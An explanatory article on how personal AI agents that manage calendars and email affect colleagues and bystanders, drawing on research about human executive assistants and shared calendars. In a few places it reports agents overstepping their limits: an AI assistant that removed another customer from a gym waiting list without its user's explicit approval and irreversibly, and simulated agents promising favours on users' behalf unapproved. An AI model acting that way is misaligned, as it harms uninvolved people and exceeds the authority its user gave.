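# How personal AI agents affect other people in shared calendars, inboxes and workplaces

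## Personal agents and the people affected by them

A personal AI agent is a computer program, usually built on a large language model, that acts in outside systems such as email or a calendar on behalf of one person. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for the user to act on, a personal agent can itself send a message, accept an invitation, cancel a meeting or edit a document. Many of these systems are shared, so a change made for one person appears in other people's work. Those people gave the agent no instructions and may not know that an agent acted. This raises the questions of whether the agent needs their agreement, what it should tell them, how hard it should bargain with them, and who repairs the damage when it gets something wrong.

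### What current products can do

Google describes its Gemini Spark as a "personal AI agent". According to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, Spark can check its user's calendar, answer invitations, suggest times when everyone is free, schedule and cancel events, and change their time or place. In Gmail it can search and summarise threads, draft messages, forward mail and reply. A user can set a task to run at a fixed time or when something happens, such as a flight delay. Google still labels Spark experimental and does not offer it in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Nigeria.

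Microsoft's counterpart is Copilot Cowork. According to Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork*, it can send email, schedule meetings, manage files and, for people with a work or school account, post in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat. The first example in Microsoft's launch announcement is calendar triage. Cowork reviews the user's schedule, flags conflicts and "low-value meetings", and proposes changes. Once the user approves, it accepts, declines or reschedules meetings and blocks out time for focused work. The user sets the priorities, so a meeting flagged as low-value may be one its organiser badly needs.

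ChatGPT reaches the same systems through connections to a person's Microsoft or Google account. OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* says that, with the right permissions, ChatGPT can create, update, cancel or delete events on a shared calendar and send mail from a shared mailbox or on its behalf. Eligible users who connect Gmail can also create tasks that start when a new message arrives, so a colleague can trigger the agent by emailing its user.

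Some agents' actions follow standing rules. Microsoft's *Calendar Instructions in Outlook and Copilot* describes a feature that lets a user tell Copilot once, in plain language, to decline every meeting that conflicts with an existing one. An organiser may then receive a refusal even though nobody considered the invitation when it arrived.

The makers' pages show which tools an agent has, but not how well it uses them. In Office 365 for IT Pros' *The Sadly Unfulfilled Promise of the Outlook Calendar Agent*, a tester asked Microsoft's calendar agent to enter a plan of indoor cycling sessions. The agent asks for confirmation each time it creates an entry, but it still put the first week's two rides at the same hour on Friday. Telling it not to double-book did not help. The mistake appeared only in the tester's own calendar, but in a meeting with six guests it would have appeared in seven calendars.

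### Who gives permission and who bears the effects

The user is the person the agent acts for, whom lawyers and economists call the principal. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, which tests how well AI agents bargain for their users, compares these agents to attorneys, estate agents and financial advisers, who owe their principals care, loyalty and confidentiality. An affected person is anyone else whose time, duties, information or reputation the agent's action changes. Loyalty to the user does not determine what the agent owes an affected person, and may conflict with it.

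The person affected by an agent is often a colleague, but not always. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives the examples of a change to a code repository that alters a colleague's work and a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. In August 2026 Australia's cyber-security agency, ASD (2026), drew attention to a news report of an incident similar to the second example, in which an AI assistant removed another customer from a gym's waiting list. Its user had not explicitly approved that step, and the agent could not reverse it. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) adds that the user had only asked whether the agent could move him up the list. The other customer had no dealings with the agent or, as far as these accounts show, with its user.

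The user gives an agent permission by connecting an account, and in a company an administrator may also have to approve the connection. The agent then inherits the user's permissions. Google's *Create content, schedule events, and coordinate tasks across Workspace* (2026) states that if the user cannot open a file, neither can Gemini. This rule protects files the user isn't allowed to see, but not the colleagues whose messages and appointments the user can see.

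OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and connect to channels such as Slack and WhatsApp. One employee may, within the rules, connect it to a shared workspace, a mailbox or a team calendar, and the agent can then combine the comments, schedules and working habits of everyone who uses them. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this asymmetric consent in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*. Beyond data, *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) asks whose consent should govern when an agent's action affects bystanders who never dealt with it.

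The makers build in checks, but these also rely on the user's approval. Cowork asks for approval before "actions involving other people", such as sending email, though for a recurring task it may ask only once, at setup, so that the task can run unattended later. In Google's Workspace apps, Gemini shows a preview card before it sends an email or schedules a meeting, and the user can edit the card, confirm it or cancel. User approval is the user's permission for the agent to take an action. It differs from third-party consent, which is the affected person's own agreement to the action, or to dealing with an agent at all. Notice is information given to the affected person about what was done, by what agent and for whom, and a person can receive it without having agreed to anything.

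A scheduling feature in Outlook and Teams gives the user more information and control than the other person in the meeting. Microsoft lets a user mark a one-to-one meeting as one that Copilot may reschedule, and choose acceptable days and times. If the user later accepts or schedules something that clashes, Copilot moves the one-to-one to the nearest available time within those limits and notifies the user. The other person gets an ordinary meeting update that doesn't mention Copilot, as if the user had changed the time by hand. Microsoft says it is working on this. The other person can decline the new time, in which case Copilot stops managing the meeting, but they have no say in whether the feature is on.

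Some agents act under their own names. Microsoft (2026) released Scout, an always-on agent, as an experiment in June 2026 and gave it a separate identity in the company directory so that an organisation can attribute work to it. This helps an administrator trace the agent's work, but whether it helps a colleague who receives an invitation depends on what the invitation shows.

### Commitments, burdens and disclosures

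A commitment is an obligation, or a reasonable expectation of conduct, that an action creates for someone. Taraz and colleagues built a simulated company in which four employees let their agents divide up the tasks of a sprint, a short fixed period of work. To get the task its user wants, an agent can offer a favour, such as having its user help a colleague with a review. Taraz and colleagues point out that neither employee approved such an offer. The colleague may now plan around the help, and the user must either keep the promise or break it. Whether the promise legally binds the user depends on the agent's authority, the power to act for someone with binding effect, but the colleague will expect the help either way.

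A burden is the time, attention or rework that an action requires of someone, or the disruption it causes them, whether or not it commits them to anything. Copilot's rescheduled one-to-one is a small burden. The other person reads the update, checks the new time and perhaps shifts something else to make room. Copilot stops rescheduling an event after moving it five times, so one colleague can go through this five times for the same meeting.

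A disclosure passes information about someone to people who did not have it. Jin and colleagues imagine a laboratory whose members share one agent, which a student asks to remember a medical appointment on Friday afternoon. When another student later asks the agent who is available on Friday, the first student's private information may shape the answer, even though there is no attacker and neither student intends it. Whether a disclosure is wrong depends on both what the information is and where it goes. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a home address, which belongs in a delivery form but not in a group email about a friend's birthday dinner.

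A single message can affect someone in several ways. Suppose an agent writes to a client that its user's colleague is back from sick leave and will send the figures by Thursday. The colleague now has a deadline, an evening's work and a client who knows about the illness. Another email can withdraw the deadline, but the client will still know about the illness. Google tells users to undo one of Spark's actions by following the link in its confirmation and making the change in the relevant app. This works for a calendar entry but not for information someone has already read.

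### An hour for Ana, Ben, Chen and Dana

Most cases are much less dramatic than the gym. Suppose that Ana, Ben, Chen and Dana work for the same company and can see one another's calendars, though some entries show only as "busy". On Monday morning Ana tells her agent to find an hour this week for the four of them. No hour is free for everyone. Four come close:

- Tuesday at 10, if Ben gives up a block of time he has set aside for writing;
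- Wednesday at 2, if Chen moves a call with a supplier;
- Thursday at 4, if Dana moves an entry marked "busy";
- Friday at 9, if Ana moves her one-to-one with Eli, a colleague who has nothing to do with the meeting.

Every choice requires someone to move something already in their calendar, and the agent can see the entries but not how disruptive moving them would be. Dana's could be a hospital appointment she has waited two months for, or a reminder to file her expenses. Ben's writing block looks easiest to move because nobody else is in it, but it may be his only quiet morning before a deadline. Ana has not said who should give way, whether the agent may write to the others, or whether it should check with her first.

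The agent has several ways to proceed, and they touch different people.

| What the agent does | Whom it touches |
|---|---|
| Reads the four calendars | Ben, Chen and Dana, whose entries it takes in, and anyone whose name appears in them. Nobody's week changes yet. |
| Emails the others to ask what they could move | Ben, Chen and Dana, who each have to read, think and answer, including the two who will turn out not to have to move anything. |
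| Sends an invitation for one of the hours | All three, and above all the one with the clash, who must now rearrange something or decline. Anyone who accepts has a commitment. |
| Places a hold, a provisional entry that keeps an hour free | Whoever's calendar carries the hold, and anyone else who wants to book that person for the hour. Holding all four options blocks four hours for a meeting that needs one. |
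| Moves an existing meeting | Everyone in that meeting. On Friday this is Eli, who was never part of the request. |

The agent cannot always take the last of these steps alone. It can normally move a meeting that Ana organised, or one on a calendar that she has the right to edit, so it may be able to move her one-to-one with Eli but not Chen's call with the supplier. That makes Friday easier to arrange, regardless of whose time matters most. Friday also looks considerate because Ana is the only one of the four who has to move anything, but it inconveniences a fifth person, Eli, who may have to move something in turn.

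Researchers were studying situations like this one long before AI agents could book meetings. Computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW) is the field that examines how people use technology to work together and how computer systems can support their coordination. It took shape in the 1980s, draws on both social science and computer science, and often studies shared calendars, email and documents that several people edit at once. It is useful here because it looks at the group around a tool as well as the person operating it, and so has had to deal with tools that make work for people who get nothing from them. If Ana's agent books Tuesday at 10 and everybody turns up, a test that scored the agent on her request alone would record a success. A CSCW researcher would also ask how the meeting affected Ben's time for writing.

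## How human assistants handle other people's time

Administrative and executive assistants have long done much of what Ana's agent does for her. They read a manager's mail, keep the calendar, turn visitors away and ask other people to move their meetings. In *Assistance*, Erickson, Danis and colleagues (2008) called this perhaps the most typical form of one person working in support of another, and noted that researchers had hardly studied it.

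Erickson and colleagues studied assistants, the people they supported and their managers, and built a model of the work and the skills it takes. *Intelligent Assistants* (Dhiman, Wächter and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on human assistants and draws on that study to describe how they skim email, block out time, keep track of what is going on and compile information for the principal. Good assistants also observe closely, and learn the principal's preferences and the state of the work.

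The review's model consists of a principal, an assistant and a client, who may be a patient or a pupil. The assistant keeps track of what the other two need. Eli doesn't fit this model well, because a client is someone the principal wants to serve and Eli is only someone whose meeting is in the way.

Dhiman and colleagues extracted forty activities from seven studies. Assistants began 53% of them on their own initiative, either under a standing assignment or because they sensed a need, and principals asked for 35%. The review describes the 53% as a share of its articles, but no number of articles out of seven gives that figure, and it matches 21 of the forty activities. Many of the examples come from operating theatres and classrooms, where the principal is often close enough to object at once, so they are a poor guide to how freely an office assistant moves meetings.

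### Articulation work

Erickson and colleagues listed "articulation work" among their keywords. CSCW took the term from sociology, where it means the work of fitting people's separate tasks together: finding out who needs what and by when, agreeing on an order, chasing what is late and rearranging the rest when something slips. If someone's task is to write a report, the articulation work includes getting the figures from Chen in time and finding an hour when Dana can check the draft. People do this work on the same day as their own tasks, and *Striking a Balance* (Harr, 2009) examines how they balance the two.

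Automating a task often still leaves someone to do the articulation work. *Impacts of machine learning on work* gives the example of a system that answers computer users' support questions. Someone still has to notice the problem, collect the information the system needs, explain the diagnosis and carry out the repair. An essay in Public Seminar describes a similar shift in universities, where secretaries used to connect people with one another and with the services they needed. Software replaced many of those jobs, and more senior staff took on much of the labour.

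Many people would like to hand this work over. *My AI versus the Company AI* (Sandberg, Hoy and Ortlieb, 2019), a study done for Google, drew on interviews with a dozen office workers and observation of work at three companies. Participants spent between 30% and 60% of the working day on "peripheral" tasks, which contribute only indirectly to the goals of their job. The more peripheral a task was, the more they wanted to be rid of it. Perry, a financial analyst in Zurich, needed weekly sales data from colleagues across Africa, and he considered it a waste of time to fix the same inconsistencies every week before he could produce his forecast.

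Sandberg and colleagues also noticed that one person's peripheral task is often central to someone else's job. Travel expenses, for example, are a nuisance to the traveller but the daily work of the accounts department. This matters for personal agents because one of their services is chasing people. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an agent that follows up on missing inputs before a manager's deadline. Such an agent could save Perry a good part of his week, but his colleagues would get more reminders.

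### Deciding who gets in

*Administrative Assistants as Interruption Mediators* (Dabbish and Baker, 2003) gives the most detailed account of how an assistant decides about another person's request. The researchers interviewed six assistants at one university, for an hour each, about specific times when someone had wanted to interrupt their boss. The assistants worked for deans or "star" faculty, and the researchers chose them because they had a reputation for doing the job well. Four of the six were full gatekeepers, who sat next to or just outside the boss's office and controlled almost all visits and calls.

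Dabbish and Baker used the interviews to write 37 production rules, which are instructions of the form "if this is the case, do that". They could trace 22 of the rules to something an assistant had said. Of the other 15, nine only set goals or carry out a decision already made, and six rest on the researchers' own judgement. The rules compare the importance of an interruption with a threshold, which is the minimum importance it needs to get through. Both use the same four levels.

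| Level | Who is asking | What they want | What the manager is doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Family; the university president | A sick child; a meeting with the president | Has put up a do-not-disturb sign, so only interruptions at this level get through |
| High | A close colleague, such as a co-author | Help with a grant proposal due within 24 hours | In a meeting called at very short notice or with very important people |
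| Routine | Other colleagues; students | A lab meeting with a graduate student | In a regularly scheduled meeting |
| Low | A stranger | A conversation with an unknown colleague from another university | In a casual, unscheduled meeting |

Suppose Ana has a human assistant outside her office, and Ben comes to the door during her regular one-to-one with Eli. Ben is an ordinary colleague, so the assistant applies the rule for callers of routine importance and asks what he wants. He says a client has moved a deadline to tonight and he can't finish without Ana's approval. The assistant combines how much this matters to Ben with how much Ben matters to Ana. If the combined importance is high, as with the grant proposal, it exceeds the routine threshold for interrupting the one-to-one, and the assistant lets Ben in. If Ana has put up a do-not-disturb sign, Ben has to wait, even with the same deadline.

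A co-author of Ana's would have reached her more easily than Ben. Assistants generally assumed that important callers had important business and didn't ask about it, and they gave family and the president immediate access if they could. So the assistant considers Ben's need but discounts it according to his standing with Ana. Eli's need hardly counts, because the rules rate the meeting that Ben would interrupt but don't separately consider how the interruption would affect the other person in it.

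Dabbish and Baker called the rules a first draft. They planned to test them against the decisions assistants make and the preferences of the people those assistants support, but not against the preferences of people like Ben.

### Sorting the manager's mail

An email can wait in a way that a visitor at the door cannot, so the assistant has more choices than to admit or refuse. Gruen, Sidner and colleagues, in *A Collaborative Assistant for Email*, interviewed managers and assistants in several divisions of a large American technology company in the late 1990s, and watched them work through email together. Senior executives commonly had an assistant print the day's messages and went through them page by page at a daily meeting. The researchers saw five kinds of help:

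- **Pre-processing:** gathering extra information and preparing an item before the manager sees it.
- **Filtering and prioritising:** choosing which messages need the manager's attention, in what order, and whether any justifies an immediate interruption.
- **Adding relevant information:** for example, reminding the manager which organisation a sender belongs to.
- **Carrying out complex tasks:** performing many steps in response to one short request.
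- **Drawing attention to items of interest:** pointing out, say, that a message mentions a colleague.

All five serve the manager, but some also help the sender. Reminding the manager who a sender is may get that sender a better answer. Filtering helps the sender whose message moves to the top of the pile but makes someone else wait longer.

In a second experiment, volunteers handled their email by talking to a researcher who shared control of the screen. They mostly gave narrow commands when Gruen and colleagues asked them to pretend the researcher was a computer, but they talked about what they were trying to achieve when they could treat the researcher as a person who understood email and calendars. People speak to today's chatbots more freely than they would have spoken to software in 1999, but Ana's instruction to find an hour this week is still a narrow command. If she had added that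 the four of them must agree a price before Friday, her agent could have worked out that Friday at 9 might be too late.

*Working Together Inside an Emailbox* (Muller and Gruen, 2005) reports on interviews with sixteen assistants to senior managers at a large technology corporation. All sixteen had access to their manager's main email account, and eight said the manager received more than 100 messages on a typical day. Most of the assistants' difficulties came from sharing an inbox with their manager. In nine of the pairs, the manager and assistant copied each other on outgoing mail, and five assistants checked the sent folder to see what the manager had already answered.

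Four assistants typed notes into incoming messages for the manager to read. Muller and Gruen give an example in which an assistant summarises a long invitation to speak and reports having already declined it: "It's the week you're in Denver. I've told them no." Few managers would mind this when the dates clearly clash. The organisers got a quick answer, but they lost the chance to offer another week unless the refusal invited one.

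### Hired strangers with part of an inbox

The assistants in these interviews worked in the same organisation as their manager, whom they knew. *EmailValet*, a 2013 paper by Kokkalis, Köhn and colleagues, describes a setup closer to a personal agent. Its email program let a remote assistant hired online read part of a user's inbox and turn the messages into a list of tasks.

The researchers first surveyed 585 people in the United States. Of these, 38.1% would share none of their mail with such an assistant, and another 35.4% would share only a few messages they picked by hand. EmailValet therefore showed the assistant only the latest 100 messages by default, with no search function. Users could set rules to exclude more messages, such as any about banking or from a relative. Assistants could create tasks but not delete mail, and the program logged each of their actions for the user to read.

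Three assistants, paid $8 an hour, then worked for 28 people for a week. The 16 participants who used the program consistently enough for a comparison completed 58.4% of their email tasks when they could see the assistant's list, 29.3% when they had to make their own, and 26.3% with no list. Users accepted 62.1% of the assistants' suggested tasks on the first day and 84.8% on the last, probably because the assistants got feedback and came to know them. When assistants missed a task, it was usually because they lacked context, and they asked for a short fact file on each user.

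The partial view and the log protected the users. Eleven of the 28 grew more comfortable during the week, nobody grew less so, and hardly anyone consulted the log. The people who had written the emails could not see the log or change what was shared, because the inbox's owner set those rules. One participant first hid her boyfriend's messages, then shared them because they contained things for her to do. An assistant told Kokkalis and colleagues that reading mail between clients and their families felt like invading their privacy, but did it because it was the job.

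### How assistants can spare other people

These researchers mostly recorded how assistants help their managers. Their evidence comes from assistants and the people they work for, not from the people they turned down or asked to reschedule. The following account of practices that protect other people is therefore partly inference.

Some assistants write messages under their own names, and others write under their manager's. The US Department of Labor (2006), in a letter about overtime rules, describes an executive assistant who drafts replies for the company president to review and sign. The recipient sees the president's name, but the president has read the reply. According to Brown University's *Sent by settings for delegates and shared mailboxes*, a manager whose assistant sends mail directly from the manager's account can choose whether recipients see "sent by" and the assistant's address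 or a message that looks as if it came straight from the account. It is a fairly safe inference that assistants serve colleagues better when they write under their own names. If Ben knows that Ana's assistant turned down his request, he knows that Ana may not have considered it, and he knows whom to ask again. The same question arises over what an AI agent should disclose about itself.

Assistants also need to know which meetings can move. Dabbish and Baker's rules cover three kinds of meeting, which is direct evidence that assistants make this distinction. Duke Today (2019) profiles Mary Greenway, an executive assistant who tries to leave half an hour between her manager's meetings for travel and preparation, and to keep early mornings clear for email. She marks these blocks "office time" on the calendar. Greenway knows what each block is for, which the label doesn't show, so she can judge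 whether it could be given up. *How to partner with an executive assistant*, a practitioner's guide, says that assistants can also reschedule large meetings and suggest that a weekly meeting is no longer useful.

All of that knowledge is about the manager's own week. It is less clear whether assistants know as much about the other side's week. The obvious way to learn about it would be to ask the other side's assistant. Muller and Gruen found their sixteen interviewees through a council of senior assistants, which had an online space for questions and tips. One executive had three assistants, including a technical assistant who was his main link to the managers below him. *New to the Executive Assistant Role*, advice from the training company The EA Campus, recommends that newcomers meet their counterparts over lunch or coffee.

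Assistants may use these contacts to settle whose meeting moves, although this is an inference. Ana's assistant could ring Dana's and ask how fixed Thursday at 4 is. "Not at all" or "please don't touch it" would be enough, and Dana's hospital appointment would stay private. According to the practitioner's guide, assistants who report to one central manager come to see other assistants as their main team, whereas those who report to a leader identify with that leader's team. If so, reporting to a central manager probably makes such calls easier.

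The evidence that assistants repair offence is the thinnest. The entry *Executive Secretaries and Executive Administrative Assistants* in O*NET OnLine, an American database of occupations, lists building constructive working relationships among the job's activities. One of Muller and Gruen's assistants wanted to keep things in order "to minimize escalations". SAIS's *Professional Assistants* (2026), a training handout, says that assistants set the tone for their office and its reputation. An assistant who takes this seriously would presumably apologise to Eli after cancelling on him twice and make sure someone else gave way the third time. That is a reasonable guess about good practice, but these sources don't describe anyone doing it.

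### Where the comparison with AI agents breaks down

Colleagues know the assistant who controls access to a manager, and they can complain to her. She will have to deal with them again and may need favours from them, so she has her own reason to treat them decently, whatever her manager wants. An AI agent has no standing with colleagues to lose. If Copilot moves Eli's one-to-one in Ana's name, he will be annoyed with her. She will learn that the meeting has moved, but she won't know he minds unless he tells her.

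Human assistants don't always provide this protection. Muller and Gruen came across a company that invited the public to email a named executive, who read none of the messages. One clerical worker read the mail for several executives and forwarded it around the company. Neither she nor her manager kept track of what happened next, so nobody could tell whether a particular writer had received an answer. The people who wrote in didn't know she existed, so they could hardly complain to her. EmailValet's assistants were also unknown to the families whose messages they read. A personal agent that works unannounced inside its user's account resembles these workers more than it resembles the gatekeeper, although it could keep a list of everyone still waiting for a reply much more easily than the clerk could.

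A human assistant can also handle only a limited number of requests. EmailValet's assistants got through about three messages a minute, and Kokkalis and colleagues calculated that one assistant working a full day could serve 36 users, though one of the assistants thought 20 would be about right. They were only reading and making lists, and negotiating a meeting takes longer. A human assistant trying to find an hour for Ana has good reason to start with the person most likely to be flexible, because every extra enquiry takes up the assistant's time as well as the other person's. An agent can write to Ben, Chen and Dana at once, or to thirty people, with almost no extra effort, but each of them still has to stop, check a calendar and answer.

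Even the best human assistants are an imperfect model, because their job is to put one person first. One of Muller and Gruen's interviewees said the goal was to "make the boss look good", and the practitioner's guide recommends routing requests to protect the leader's concentration. Other people are often worse off as a result. Greenway keeps early mornings empty, which helps her manager but inconveniences anyone who can only meet at eight. Under Dabbish and Baker's rules, how Ben is treated depends on his value to Ana.

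An agent can reproduce this bias without the personal ties that moderate it. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that adapt to their users, describes "delegation assistants" that learn a user's preferences and, over time, make decisions that fit the user's habits. If Ana usually reschedules her meetings with Eli when her week gets crowded, such an agent may learn to do the same.

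## What shared calendars and scheduling tools ask of colleagues

Ana's agent can look for a free hour only because Ben, Chen and Dana record their appointments in calendars it can see. Keeping a calendar current takes effort, and in the 1980s many office workers didn't bother. Office software then often included automatic meeting scheduling. The organiser gave the system a list of names, and it checked each person's calendar, found a time when they were all free and notified them. People spent a lot of time arranging meetings, but hardly anyone used the feature, even in the companies and laboratories that produced it.

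### Who does the work and who gets the benefit

Grudin (1988), in *Why CSCW Applications Fail*, blamed this partly on a mismatch between who benefited and who did the extra work. The person who called the meeting benefited, usually a manager or a manager's secretary. The manager's subordinates had to keep electronic calendars that they would not otherwise have used.

Grudin relied on data from Susan Ehrlich, who had studied how people used an early electronic calendar at the company that developed it. Managers and executives used theirs to communicate with the people around them, and their secretaries kept the entries up to date. Palen and Grudin's *Discretionary Adoption of Group Support Software* reports that about one in four individual contributors (employees who manage nobody) used the electronic calendar. The others kept a paper calendar, which they could carry into meetings, or none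 at all. If a manager wanted an hour with four of these employees, the scheduler would typically find three empty calendars, treat all that time as free and book people who were already busy.

Scheduling a meeting among managers was not much easier. Their calendars were up to date, but Ehrlich found that for managers "free time is never really free". Booking a manager's open hour without permission could make that manager reject the whole system, so it was still sensible for organisers to phone the secretary first.

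Companies built the feature anyway. Grudin thought this was because managers decide what to develop, and they easily see how a product would help someone like themselves but overlook the work it makes for others. He also asked how to weigh the benefit against that work. He questioned whether a tool is worth having if it takes an hour a week from every member of a group and saves one person an hour a week, and whether the answer changes if that person is the vice president.

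Grudin saw the same imbalance in recorded voice messages, because speaking is faster than typing but listening is slower than reading. He thought people might accept them if everyone sent about as many as they received, or if the speaker outranked the listener. With email, sender and recipient generally shared the effort fairly, but that may change when an agent writes for one of them.

### Two attempts to fix the scheduler

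Woitass (1990) tried to work around colleagues' missing electronic calendars with a system of software agents. The agents checked the calendars of people who kept them and asked everyone else directly. Palen and Grudin call the system a technical success, but people didn't use it, because it still required effort from those who saw no benefit.

Today's agents could take over some of that effort. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents handle information when they serve several people, includes a coordinator that writes to each attendee about a proposed time. It proposes an hour on Wednesday afternoon to Avi and asks for any constraints, preferences or other context. Avi's AI assistant replies that Avi is available and has no known conflicts. Avi doesn't have to do the work that made Woitass's system fail, as long as the assistant really knows what Avi is doing on Wednesday.

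A calendar shows when someone is busy but not how much the appointment matters. Beard and colleagues (1990) addressed this with a program that let people give each appointment a priority that others could see. It did well in controlled experiments but had problems in field tests, partly because it didn't connect with the other programs people used. Users were also reluctant to set priorities, since they could easily offend a colleague whose meeting ranked below "high". If Ben had marked his meeting with Chen as unimportant so that Ana could book over it, Chen would have seen the mark too.

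A personal agent can keep such rankings private, so Ben could tell his agent which meetings matter least without telling Chen. But if the agent keeps moving the same colleague's meeting, that colleague will probably work out the ranking.

### Tools that fail even when everyone would gain

Markus and Connolly (1990) showed that a scheduler might fail even if everyone benefited equally from it, although Grudin's argument suggests it would succeed. In their model, as Grudin explains in *Groupware and Social Dynamics*, each person does best by using what others contribute and contributing nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone ends up worse off when each follows their own interest.

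Some invented numbers show how this could happen with calendars. Suppose each of our four colleagues spends ten minutes a week keeping a calendar current, and each current calendar saves each of the other three people five minutes. If all four keep theirs current, everyone spends ten minutes and saves fifteen. If only Chen stops, Chen still saves fifteen minutes and spends none. Ana, Ben and Dana have the same reason to stop, because stopping frees ten minutes whatever the others do. But if all four stop, each loses a net gain of five minutes a week.

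A tool can also fail because it starts with too few users. Even if everyone would benefit once most of the group had joined, early users get little from it and may give up before the others join. Grudin contrasts this with a company that made its employees use voice messaging. The system failed at first because many recipients ignored it. Top management then removed the receptionists who took messages, so employees had to use the system, and even some of its critics came to like it. Few managers would take such a drastic step to get employees to use a shared calendar.

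Grudin recommends reducing the work and giving each person a reason to do it. In the example above, if the calendar also reminded its owner of appointments and this saved the owner twelve minutes a week, keeping it current would be worthwhile even if nobody else kept theirs current.

### Calendars at Microsoft and Sun

By the mid-1990s, employees of some technology companies routinely kept shared calendars. Palen and Grudin studied two of these companies, Microsoft and the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Palen spent three months in a Microsoft development division, where she interviewed five people and used the calendar herself. Twelve interviews at Sun followed, using 40 questions based partly on what she had learned at Microsoft. Palen and Grudin then emailed a 20-question survey to about 3,000 people at each company.

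| | Microsoft | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar program | Schedule+ | Calendar Manager |
| Survey response rate | About 30% | About 50% |
| Recorded at least three-quarters of their appointments | 75% | 81% |
| What colleagues could see by default | Free and busy times only | The full content of each entry |
| Kept the default privacy settings | 81% | 82% |
| Felt at least some peer pressure to use the calendar | 59% | 50% |

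Palen and Grudin estimated how widely the calendar was used by asking respondents how many of their co-workers used it, rather than by counting users among the respondents, because they expected non-users to be less likely to answer. They concluded that at least 75% of people used it at both companies. Conditions at both were favourable for a calendar program, since each company had written its own and every employee had a networked computer.

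People used the calendars without orders from senior managers, partly because the programs had become useful to them. At Microsoft, 93% of developers considered automatic reminders important, compared with 60% of administrative assistants. Developers who kept a calendar for its reminders also made it possible for others to schedule meetings with them.

Colleagues also influenced people's decisions to use electronic calendars. Microsoft's program sent its invitations by email, so people who didn't use it kept seeing that others did, and 74% of respondents at Microsoft said they had started partly because of this. One Microsoft manager declined requests from people who hadn't checked the manager's calendar and told them to look at it. People without an electronic calendar often missed meetings because nobody had told them.

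Respondents at both companies reported pressure from peers more often than from managers. Among Microsoft's managers, 80% felt pressure from colleagues and 40% from their staff, but only 23% from the managers above them. The share of people who felt no pressure may be misleading, since many of them said they were the ones applying it.

This weakens the case that a group will use such a tool only if management orders it to, but it doesn't show that everyone joined willingly. Someone who would miss meetings by not using the tool has a limited choice. Personal agents could create similar pressure. If Ana's agent books any hour that looks free, Ben has to enter every commitment in his calendar or have meetings booked over it, even if he has never used an agent.

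### How the default changed the way people asked

About four in five respondents at each company kept the default privacy settings, although the two companies' defaults were nearly opposite. As a result, employees at the two companies developed different habits for arranging meetings.

At Sun, an employee could open a colleague's calendar and read what each appointment was. People used this to judge which meeting would be easier to move, or to allow half an hour for a colleague to get back from an appointment across town. They then usually wrote an ordinary email suggesting a time. Sun's program could also pick a time automatically, but people found this useful only for very large meetings, because for others they could choose a better time by reading the entries.

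Microsoft employees could see only when colleagues were free or busy. They usually found a gap and sent a meeting request for that time without discussing it first. The recipient accepted or declined with a keystroke. Palen and Grudin say that this can strike outsiders as very blunt, for example when the request comes from a stranger and is the first the recipient has heard of the meeting. The practice was also unreliable, since the sender couldn't tell which busy periods might be movable.

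Suppose Ana's agent is considering Thursday at 4 for a meeting with Dana, who has a hospital appointment then. Under Sun's default, the agent would see the appointment and leave it alone, but everyone else on the network could see it too unless Dana had remembered to lock the entry. Under Microsoft's default, the appointment stays private, but Dana has more to answer because the agent must either ask her or send an invitation and wait for her to decline.

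Defaults probably matter as much for agents. If a product sends invitations unless the user tells it to ask first, most users will probably keep that setting, and their colleagues will have to get used to receiving invitations without discussion.

### What the entries leave out

Palen and Grudin report that people at Sun rarely or never abused open calendars, although those unfamiliar with such calendars often worry that managers will use them for surveillance. They believe nobody wanted to drive colleagues into abandoning a tool so useful for coordination. But when McKechnie and Beatty interviewed 22 professionals in Boston and Detroit two decades later for *Contemporary calendar management* (2015), one woman said that her boss, who looked at her calendar every day, had seen a reminder to take antibiotics and asked why she was taking them. She began to write vaguer entries and to disguise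 personal appointments, such as a manicure, as meetings.

Some participants had to protect their calendars from colleagues. The same woman entered personal events in the evening so that nobody would book her at six. A 41-year-old man complained that colleagues booked any open time they found instead of calling to ask whether he was busy. They also changed or deleted entries in his calendar while arranging group meetings, so he kept copies. Another participant said that people who sent a meeting request without first checking the calendar seemed "rude". That expectation is reasonable only if the person being invited keeps an accurate calendar.

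Many calendars are inaccurate. *Augmenting Shared Personal Calendars* (Tullio, Goecks and colleagues, 2002) reports a two-month study of a group of seven at an American university, who attended only 52% of the 381 events in their calendars. People may leave a regular meeting in place after they stop going, or keep an entry as a reminder of something they know they will miss. Five of the seven were students, whose habits may differ from those of office workers, but the result is a reason not to treat every entry as a fixed commitment.

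Tullio and colleagues built a calendar program that estimated how likely each person was to attend an event. It also showed each calendar's owner who had looked at their entries, so people got some information in return for sharing. Current AI agents can make better guesses from an entry's wording and related emails, but they would still have trouble if someone had labelled a manicure as a meeting.

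### One request through Calendar.help

Calendars are even less help when the other person works elsewhere and doesn't share one. In *Calendar.help* (2017), Cranshaw, Elwany and colleagues describe an assistant for such cases, which they built at Microsoft Research and tested in several trials. Users copied it into an email, as they might a human assistant. Existing algorithms could find a time that suited several people, but they didn't capture much of what people want from a meeting, so Calendar.help combined software with human workers.

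Suppose Ana wants to meet Farah, a supplier at another company. The request would go through these steps:

1. Ana emails Farah to suggest a meeting next week, and copies in the assistant, which the researchers call Cal.
2. The system breaks the request into small questions, such as whether it concerns a new meeting and how long the meeting should last. Software answers the questions it can. A worker with no special training answers the others, and sees only the information needed for each.
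3. Cal checks Ana's calendar and emails Farah several times when Ana is free.
4. Farah compares these with her own calendar and replies in her own words. Software or a worker then matches her reply to the times on offer.
5. If one suits her, Cal enters the meeting in Ana's calendar and sends Farah an invitation that she can add to hers. If she doesn't reply, she gets up to two reminders.

At any point, a request that doesn't fit the routine goes to a worker with scheduling experience, who can read the whole correspondence and decide what to do. The versions in the trials used little machine learning, so people did much of the work that a language model could do today.

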